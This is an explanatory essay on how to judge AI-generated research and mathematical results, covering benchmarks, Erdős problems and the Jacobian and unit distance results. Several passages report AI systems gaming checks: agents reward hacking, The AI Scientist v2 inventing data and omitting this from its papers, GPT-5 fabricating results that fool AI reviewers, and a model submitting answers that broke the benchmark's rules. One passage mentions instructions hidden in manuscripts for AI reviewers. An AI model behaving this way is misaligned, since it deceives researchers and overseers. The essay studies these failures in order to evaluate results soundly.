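Luo and colleagues also tested for data leakage, in which a system uses test data during training. They gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so a valid method should score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% accuracy, because it had made up its own data or used only part of the data it was given. Its papers sometimes did not mention this.

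An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers detected such problems with 51% accuracy, about the level of chance. When it also saw the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same group. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws, so these figures may not apply to flaws that arise naturally.

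*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes ResearchArena, a test in which coding agents carried out whole research projects. AI reviewers who saw only the papers scored the best agent's work as highly as an average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also examined the code and results showed that these scores were too high. Reward hacking also seems more common when a task is open-ended. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues found that 17 models, without any instruction to cheat, hacked the check in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% on narrower tasks that required working code.

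### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running experiments. It invented results and used tactics such as claiming huge improvements, comparing the method only with weak rivals or hiding a gap in a proof. Three older OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. The researchers used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two pass marks. They set the stricter mark to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Real papers that reached the looser mark had roughly an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

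Papers that claimed huge improvements did best, with 67% passing the stricter threshold and 82% the looser one. Even the least successful tactic, choosing weak rivals for comparison, got 32% of papers past the stricter threshold, about the same rate as real submissions.

The reviewers often noticed that something was wrong but didn't lower their scores enough. When the model o3 raised an integrity concern about a paper that claimed huge improvements, it still gave a passing score a third of the time. When Jiang and colleagues asked the reviewers to check a mixture of real and invented papers for fabrication, the share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed the stricter mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. When asked only whether a paper was fabricated, the models were right 45% to 57% of the time.

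The 82% comes only from AI reviewers, so it doesn't show how often a real conference would accept these papers. Newer AI models may also be better reviewers. But GPT-5 had no access to the reviews, and a system that could revise its papers in response to the scores might fool the reviewers more often.

AI reviewing is already common. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, and *When AI reviews science* (2026) notes that such instructions can produce unjustifiably positive reviews. AI seems safer as an assistant to human reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which AI feedback improved human reviews in 89% of cases without affecting acceptance rates.

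### A physics formula that readers can test

An idea is easier to judge when it makes exact claims. A February 2026 example concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, which describes its spin. Textbook arguments suggest that when exactly one of four or more gluons has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation.

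Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception to the textbook argument, which relies on a convenient choice of reference direction. That choice breaks down when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, called half-collinear. The exception requires either a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions or momenta that are complex numbers, so it doesn't arise in ordinary spacetime.

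The physicists calculated the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand, and the expression for six already had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case where one gluon comes in and the rest go out. It then guessed a formula for any number n of gluons:

A = the product, for m = 2 to n − 1, of ½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2+…+m)]

Each gluon has a pair of numbers that describes its momentum, and all the pairs add up to zero. For two pairs (a, b) and (c, d), s is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of bc − ad. The expression 2+…+m is the sum of the pairs for gluons 2 to m.

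Anyone can try this formula on numbers. For four gluons, the calculation by hand gave

½ [s(2,3)·s(4,1) + s(1,2)·s(3,4)]

Suppose gluons 2, 3 and 4 have the pairs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3), so gluon 1 has (−3, −4). Then every s is −1, and both formulas give 1. If gluons 2 and 3 swap pairs, both formulas give 0.

These agreements are limited evidence, because GPT-5.2 Pro worked out its guess from the small cases. A limiting case is a separate test. By Weinberg's soft theorem, the amplitude must approach the amplitude for the other n − 1 gluons multiplied by ½ [s(n−1, n) + s(n, 1)] as the energy of gluon n shrinks to zero. In the formula, only the last factor involves gluon n directly. Since all the pairs add up to zero, s(1, 2+…+(n−1)) equals s(n, 1), so the last factor matches the theorem's, and the remaining factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons.

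OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it. That derivation was not fully independent, since both models came from OpenAI. The physicists also checked the formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building larger amplitudes from smaller ones. This check is stronger evidence because the recursion predates both models by decades.

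Later work also supports the result. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) starts from a curved spacetime and recovers one contribution to the expected amplitude. In a footnote to *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, Miller (2026) accepts that these amplitudes are not always zero, though Miller is working with Guevara on another paper and so isn't fully independent.

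### Could a reward measure a good question?

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a competitor's account of the work, points out that the physicists, not GPT-5.2 Pro, identified both the question and the half-collinear case, building on earlier observations by other physicists. It also reports the view of the mathematicians behind First Proof that most research consists of working out what the question is, rather than solving well-specified problems.

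The gluon work fits this view. Once the physicists had asked about the half-collinear case, every later step had a check, but no comparable check could have led them to that question. But the view doesn't fit every discovery. Mathematicians had known the primitive-sets conjecture since 1966, and the hard part was finding a method to prove it.

If choosing questions is often the harder part, developers will want to train models to do it, which requires a reward. An AI judge's rating would be the cheapest. However, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that AI judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or stayed close to the paper that had prompted them, and the judges often missed this unless the researchers asked about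 it. Training on such ratings would probably produce more questions like these.

A reward could instead depend on what people learn by pursuing a question. This would be harder to fake, but the reward might take years to arrive and could favour questions that give quick results. In the automated experiments by Si and colleagues, reinforcement learning on measured results raised the ideas' average score but not the top score, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Those experiments also fixed the problem and the measure of success in advance, so they didn't reward the choice of question.

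Developers could also test whether a model, given only older papers, proposes questions that later proved fruitful. They would have to exclude the later work from its training data, and a reward based on this test would still favour questions that people had already thought of. A reward can probably teach a model to avoid questions that are untestable or already answered. It is much harder to reward a model for recognising an important question that nobody has asked, because there is no record of success to compare the question with.

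### How to test an unproved idea

Anyone who proposes an idea should name a consequence that could turn out to be false. For example, "This method will reduce errors on this dataset by at least a tenth, using the same amount of computation" could fail, while "This method may make models more reliable" is too vague to. For a physical theory, the consequence can be its prediction in a limiting case with a known answer, preferably a case that nobody used to construct the theory.

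Researchers should fix the test before anyone sees the results. They can state the data, the measure of success, the rival method and the number of runs in a dated public record. Si, Hashimoto and Yang registered their hypotheses this way. Such a record is especially important for automated systems, which may make these choices for poor reasons. When Luo and colleagues offered Agent Laboratory two equally good measures, their order in the list affected which ones it reported. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group of benchmarks 18% of the time when it had no published scores to compare, and 47% when it did.

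People with no stake in the idea should then carry it out, and reviewers should judge the results without knowing whose idea it was. The people doing the work should record every change they make. In the study by Si and colleagues, one idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the details of the method, and the organisers dropped it. If that project had succeeded, much of the credit would have belonged to the researcher. A project can also fail because of the people who carried it out, so it may be worth having a second team try a promising idea. Each attempt takes about 100 hours, so it makes sense to try known cases and small experiments first.

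Finally, someone should inspect the discarded attempts. Suppose a system tries 20 useless methods on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each method has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.6 points, so if the methods' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score around 53%. A paper that reports only that method would appear to show a three-point gain. Readers could find the other 19 in the logs, so if the developer won't release them, the gain should be treated as unconfirmed. Running the winning method once more, on data that played no part in the search, would show whether the gain is real.

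## Reading benchmark scores and success rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks use problems that somebody has already solved, so a high score shows that a model can solve hard problems, not that it has discovered anything. Companies still quote benchmark scores as evidence that their models can do research. Benchmarks of open problems come closer to measuring discovery, though models score much lower on them and the answers are harder to check.

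### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known benchmark of advanced mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. Each problem is scored one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

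A FrontierMath score depends only on the answers, so a model can earn the point for a problem without a proof. For example, a model asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers could notice that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 are both squares, and answer 100², or 10,000. That is correct, but the model hasn't shown that the pattern continues. FrontierMath's problems are far harder, but the same shortcut can work on them. On an open problem, a guess like this would be only a conjecture.

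Scores have risen quickly. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters.

On 12 June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original set. The hardest tier lost seven of its 50 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all these errors had made the stored answers wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some probably didn't, but scores from before and after the revision still aren't comparable. A model that scores 94% misses about 20 of the remaining 338 problems, so even a few undetected errors would explain a good part of its misses.

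OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. This makes its scores harder to compare with those of its competitors, because a company can benefit from seeing problems even without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. The access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained models on the problems.

### Overfitting, contamination and the tests for them

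Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, quotes Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", and gives two reasons why AI is especially prone to it. The first is that generative models optimise for the appearance of a good answer, which makes them unusually good at finding where a measure differs from the thing it measures. The second is that AI companies have a financial incentive to produce achievements that are easy to quote.

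Benchmark overfitting occurs when adapting to a particular benchmark raises a score without a matching improvement in ability on similar problems. One cause is contamination, where the solutions are in the training data. Overfitting can also happen without leaked solutions. If a company builds many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, luck inflates that score, just as the best of 20 useless methods looks better than chance.

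One test is to keep some problems secret and compare a model's scores on the secret and public ones. If a model solved 90% of 200 public problems but only 75% of 100 secret ones of the same difficulty, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, too few for this comparison, and keeps the rest private. For OpenAI's models, it would be more useful to compare scores on the problems the company has access to with scores on those it doesn't. Testing a closed model also makes the problems less secret, because the evaluator has to send them to a company's servers.

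Another test is to alter the problems. If a model has memorised that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000, asking for the sum of the first 137 exposes this, because the answer is now 18,769. A model that can apply the rule only has to square 137. The puzzle check that renamed trains and cars worked similarly, but the renaming left the right answer unchanged. Research problems are much harder to alter, since a small change can make one trivial or turn it into another open problem. A drop in the score is also ambiguous if the new version is harder.

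*From Solvers to Research* describes an "AlphaZero Test" for theorem provers, proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. The prover would be given the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a bound on the size of certain whole numbers, and would have to decide whether it is true without any outside data or theory. Mathematicians proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a great deal of modern geometry, and a prover that passed the test could not have borrowed that work. Today's language models learn from existing mathematics, so they would have to be retrained from scratch to take the test.

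The most practical test for contamination uses problems that nobody had solved when the model's training data ended. Problems with unpublished solutions, like those in First Proof, serve the same purpose. In both cases, the model must not be able to find a solution online during the test. Even then, a standard method that the model has seen many times may solve the problem, so a correct answer need not contain a new idea.

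### Scoring programs for unsolved problems

Benchmarks of open problems have no stored answers, so some use only problems whose solution would be an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a set of points with a special property.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, which grew to 50 problems in July 2026, scores each problem with a separate program called a verifier. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* explains that some verifiers accept strong evidence in place of a proof. For example, experts believe nobody can factor certain large numbers quickly without a general breakthrough. A program can easily confirm that a model has factored several of them within the time limit, but this wouldn't prove the model's method always works.

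The verifiers can confirm that an object exists but not that it doesn't. If a problem asks for a counterexample to a true conjecture, no answer can pass. Epoch roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. A perfect system might therefore solve only 30 to 45 of the 50, and a failure on any one problem is weak evidence about the model.

In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers might not recognise correct solutions. One asked for a surface with many singularities (points where it isn't smooth). The other asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot can be untied by letting the string pass through itself once. Unlike a verifier that rewards hacking, one that rejects correct solutions makes the success rate too low without making a pass less trustworthy.

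Epoch withdrew a third problem that month after deciding it was not notable enough. Such removals may be justified, but they change the success rate, so a reader comparing results from different months has to check which problems each result covers. Only OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers, although Epoch developed this benchmark independently and owns it. A buyer could in principle test thousands of candidate solutions, which would make any flaw in a verifier more dangerous.

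HorizonMath is a public benchmark of the same general type, with 113 problems. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, include ten solved problems for calibration and 103 unsolved ones. Many ask for an exact formula for a number that is so far known only as a decimal. One such number is an integral worth about 1.77425, for which GPT-5.4 Pro found

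Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The benchmark normally requires 20 digits, or fewer if the true value isn't known that accurately. Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence but not a proof, and Wang and colleagues call accepted formulas conjectures until someone proves them.

A model could also pass the check by submitting a program that computes the integral numerically, which would match every digit without revealing a formula. The instructions forbid this, and a language model inspects each answer for forbidden operations. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 10 of the 113 problems but produced another 50 answers that had the right value and broke the rules. Without the inspection, its score would have been about 53% instead of 9%. Wang and colleagues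 note that the GPT models attempted more of the problems than others did, which helps explain their high counts. The inspecting model can make mistakes too, so experts still have to examine the answers that pass.

The best score was 11.5%, from GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. The percentage alone does not show that seven of the model's 13 correct answers were to the calibration problems, which people had already solved. The other six, including the formula above, were new results that experts confirmed. Three came from the easiest group of unsolved problems and three from the middle group. No model solved any in the hardest group, where a solution would be a major breakthrough.

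### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős uses formal proofs instead of scoring programs, so it can include problems that ask for a proof of a general statement. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom say the choice was personal, but each problem's solution had to be good enough for a high-level journal if a person had produced it. This standard excludes many of the neglected problems that AI systems had solved earlier.

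Comparator checks every submission against a trusted statement of the conjecture. Fifty of those statements come from the Formal Conjectures repository, while AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them. A faulty statement could still make a conjecture too easy, as has happened in several other Lean benchmarks. Epoch AI said in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that it was looking for more experts to review the statements.

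Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access, but had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

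OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers charged the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued to around $550. The researchers recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less, which excluded a $405 disproof of Erdős problem 1. Because they had set the limit beforehand, they could not make an exception for an impressive result. The correction is imperfect because Astra was working from an overstated remaining budget and may have paced its work differently.

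The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings. It solved five conjectures across all attempts, including the main run.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
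| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many lines | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many lines a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which any two different selections have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The first n powers of two form such a set, and the largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets of n numbers whose largest is only about 22% of 2ⁿ, but Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can fall below any fixed fraction, however small.

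Problem 126 is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums made by adding each pair from n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra's strongest proof shows that it grows at least as fast as √n. If n is a million, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, though both bounds also involve constant factors.

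Astra sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. Adamczewski and Bloom think its four proofs for problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, and that its six disproofs for problem 74 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem essentially the same. These are first impressions, since deciding whether two proofs differ takes time. Still, finding several arguments for one answer suggests that the success didn't depend on a single lucky idea.

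The repeated attempts also help in comparing models. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300, so luck doesn't explain those two results, and another model with the same ability would very probably have solved them too. Without the repeats, two successes against none, out of 68 problems, would be weak evidence of a difference, because a model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would still solve none about 13% of the time.

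Because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol, the five solutions should not be read as a benchmark score of 7%. They cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each. On 56 of the other conjectures, 172 attempts produced nothing. In the main run, 3% of attempts succeeded at $300 per attempt, so the expected cost was roughly $10,000 per solution. The cheapest solution cost $47, but that figure alone would make the problems seem far easier than they were.

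The benchmark may also underestimate the models, because they have to formalise their arguments as well as find them. An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, took 18 pages as a written proof and 1.2 million lines in the later Lean version. A model with the right idea could easily run out of money before finishing such code.

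These results date from 1 September 2026, and newer models may do better. As solutions start to appear in training data, Epoch plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved at each model's training cutoff. The five published solutions will therefore make the benchmark smaller for future models.

### Tao's checklist for announced successes

In his August 2026 essay, Tao complains that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He points to First Proof as an exception. His criticisms give a reader four questions to ask about any announced success:

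1. How many problems did the system fail to solve?
2. How many attempts and how much computing did it need, including failures?
3. What did people contribute?
4. How much of the solution was already in the literature or the training data?

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, which is how other models do on the same problems.

Unreported failures are the easiest to overlook. In April 2026, Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". That August, OpenAI presented what it called a selection of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, notes that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without finding anything.

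A month later, a group of mathematicians called AGMAI asked AI companies to disclose more. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 survey replies, calls for them to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. For large releases, it also asks them to report how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. The group would prefer companies not to test advanced problems on private models at all.

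OpenAI followed some of this advice when it released 722 papers on 6 October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The papers cover 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues count full solutions to only 63% of the 372, and solutions to special cases in another 27%. Full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Without knowing how hard each set of problems was, a reader can't tell whether the model did worse or the problems were harder.

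OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. An average over results leaves out the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems had also taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. The real total could be higher or lower, depending on how long the model ran on the problems it didn't solve.

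*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from one prompt to a single agent. If so, people contributed little beyond choosing the problems, unless the prompt also gave the main idea, as it might by naming the right method. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check the rest.

Even full disclosure may not settle who did what. When a team of people and AI solved one of Epoch's open problems, about a symmetry group called M₂₃, one member said it would probably be impossible to separate the human and AI contributions sharply. Epoch at first counted the problem as solved by humans, because its rules for AI solutions required the core ideas to come clearly from AI. In September 2026 it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone,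 and it suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The number of problems counted as "solved by AI" can therefore rise through relabeling, without any new mathematics.

Contamination is especially hard to rule out when the earlier work is unpublished. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a dispute over OpenAI's solution of that problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related questions with Levent Alpöge, and they had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but it did not answer the question about training. This doesn't show that the model used the drafts, but a search of the published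 literature couldn't settle the question, and only OpenAI has the relevant records.

### What a known denominator adds

One solved problem shows that a system can solve a problem of that kind, but estimating how often it will succeed also requires knowing how many problems it attempted. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate, since a system that solves 5% of such problems would succeed on its first try one time in 20. One success in 100 problems suggests a rate of around 1%, and a system with a true rate of 5% would solve at most one of the 100 less than 4% of the time.

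FrontierMath Erdős shows how much the number of problems attempted can change the impression a result gives. A company with the same results could have truthfully announced that its model had disproved a 95-year-old conjecture by Erdős for $405, without mentioning that 63 of the 68 conjectures remained unsolved. Epoch AI describes an isolated success like this as an existence proof, and created its benchmarks partly to report failures as well as successes.

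Several large efforts have now published their denominators.

| System and problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, open Erdős problems | 700 | 13, of which 4 appear new | 1.9% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, formal statements of Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unsolved HorizonMath problems | 103 | 6 | 5.8% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October release | About 4,000 | About 230 in full | About 6% |

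The systems are not equally good, even though their shares are similar. Aletheia's 700 problems, from December 2025, included many that nobody had seriously tried. Eight months later, Bloom chose the hardest and most interesting ones for GPT-6 Astra. As models improve, people give them harder problems, so the success rate can stay almost flat while the mathematics gets much better. The budgets and checks also differed. Measuring progress requires running old and new models on the same problems under the same conditions, as FrontierMath Erdős did with its five.

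A low success rate doesn't make an individual formal proof less trustworthy, because the kernel checks each proof separately. Failures matter more when the check is weaker. More than half of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release have no complete Lean certificate. For those, a referee should remember that the written proofs came from a pool of about 4,000 problems, most of which the model failed to solve.

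## Three kinds of 2026 result taken through the checks

Readers more often have to judge a single result than a system's success rate. How to do that depends heavily on the evidence, which differs across three results from 2026. The first is a formula short enough to check by hand, the second is a written proof that specialists analyzed in detail, and the third is 17 million lines of code that nobody has read in full. For each, a reader has to ask whether the argument is valid, whether it proves the intended claim, whether the result is new and whether it matters.

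### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, computing each entry with a polynomial. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant, which is the determinant of the square grid of a map's partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near a point. If a map has a polynomial inverse, this determinant must be the same nonzero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Keller asked in 1939, is the converse, that every polynomial map of complex numbers with a constant nonzero determinant has a polynomial inverse.

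A nonzero determinant guarantees only that the map sends nearby points to different places, but the conjecture implies that it does the same for distant points.

On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

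To confirm it, a reader needs two points that the map sends to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term containing x or y disappears. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

- f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two points have the same image, so the map has no inverse.

The reader also has to confirm that the determinant is constant. Computer algebra software does this in moments, but the reader can also do it by hand. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) breaks Alpöge's map into a chain of simpler maps, and the determinant of the whole map is the product of their determinants. The steps, slightly condensed, are:

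| Step | New quantities | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (x, y, z) → (x, g, u) | g = 2 − 3xy − x²z, u = 1 + xy | x³ |
| (x, g, u) → (x, g, w) | w = gu | g |
| (x, g, w) → (C, P, Q) | C = gx, P = 4w − 3w² + 2g, Q = w² − w³ + gw | 2g² |
| (C, P, Q) → (C, P/C, Q/C²) | these are f₃, f₂ and f₁ | 1/C³ |

The product is 2x³g³/C³, which equals 2 because C = gx. Restoring the original order of the components swaps f₁ and f₃, which changes the sign, so the determinant is −2. The last step divides by C, so the calculation applies only where x and g are nonzero. But the determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 at all those points, it equals −2 everywhere.

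A gamed counterexample would probably have exploited rounding, as AlphaEvolve did when it bunched the corners of a polygon together. For example, a numerical search might return a map whose determinant is almost constant, or two points whose images agree to many digits but not exactly. The calculation above uses only whole numbers and fractions, so it involves no rounding to exploit.

A loosely worded problem could also have let a false counterexample pass. Gao notes that Pinchuk had already built a map of the real plane that sends two points to the same place although its determinant is never zero. That determinant varies, so Pinchuk's map doesn't refute the conjecture, but it would count as a counterexample to a formal statement that left out the word "constant". Alpöge's map has a determinant that is both constant and nonzero, as the conjecture requires. *Formal Verification of an Explicit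 Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms this in the proof assistant Isabelle and also proves that the map has no polynomial inverse.

The counterexample also looks new. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Van den Essen recalls learning of it within hours from a former student. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and would very likely have known of an earlier counterexample. Trying polynomials at random is unlikely to have found it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao calculates that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

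Within days, mathematicians explained how the map works. In Tao's explanation, it comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. This matches Alpöge's map, which sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0).

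Van den Essen later rebuilt essentially the same map with elementary algebra, making the simplest choice at each step, so the counterexample didn't require advanced theory. But van den Essen had already seen the answer and used its third component as a hint, so the reconstruction doesn't show that someone would soon have found the counterexample without AI.

The result matters because it partly settles a question that had been open for 87 years. Gao describes counterexamples in every dimension above two, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

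### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives more, about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, but this exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent falls towards 1 for every arrangement. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements whose exponent stays above a fixed number greater than 1.

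A reader can't confirm this by counting pairs, because the arrangements are far too large. The evidence was a written proof, so it could fail in the ways referees found in First Proof, such as through a false lemma or a real theorem misquoted at the crucial step.

The proof treats points in the plane as complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has length 1. Erdős's grid uses the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The model replaced this grid with richer number systems, called number fields, that contain many more numbers of length 1. Each field gives a grid in a high-dimensional space. The proof takes the grid points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane. In the resulting arrangement, most points have many others exactly one unit away.

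The gain comes from using ever larger number fields. Suppose, with invented figures that behave similarly to the real ones, that a field of size f gives 100^f points, each with about 2^f others at unit distance. Ignoring a factor of two, there are then about 200^f pairs at unit distance, which is the number of points raised to the power of about 1.15. This exponent stays the same however large f becomes. In a single fixed field, the number of neighbours would grow too slowly to keep the exponent constant.

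Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, reports that OpenAI's Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified its proof. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, then published their own version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They found the original proof valid but more complicated than necessary. Their version uses simpler number fields and needs only one prime with a special property, whereas the model used several. Their proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

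Sawin then sharpened each step and raised the exponent to 1.014, while the best known upper limit is 4/3. Even with Sawin's exponent, and ignoring constant factors, the number of pairs reaches twice the number of points only when there are about 2 × 10²¹ points.

Rewriting a proof is a stricter test than reading it, because whoever changes a step has to understand what it does. It also means the theorem no longer depends on OpenAI's text, since the other two proofs could still be correct if that text had an error. But they share its main strategy, so they could also share a mistake in it. The later Lean version guards against that for the theorem itself.

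Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used methods related to this technique to disprove another Erdős conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture concerns how slowly the sums and products formed from a set of numbers can both grow. It remains open for whole numbers.

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. For example, researchers had used similar sequences of number fields to pack spheres and construct error-correcting codes. The new step was to apply them to unit distances and let the fields grow without limit. Alon believes that every mathematician in the area had thought about the problem, and none had solved it, so the AI is very unlikely to have copied a complete solution.

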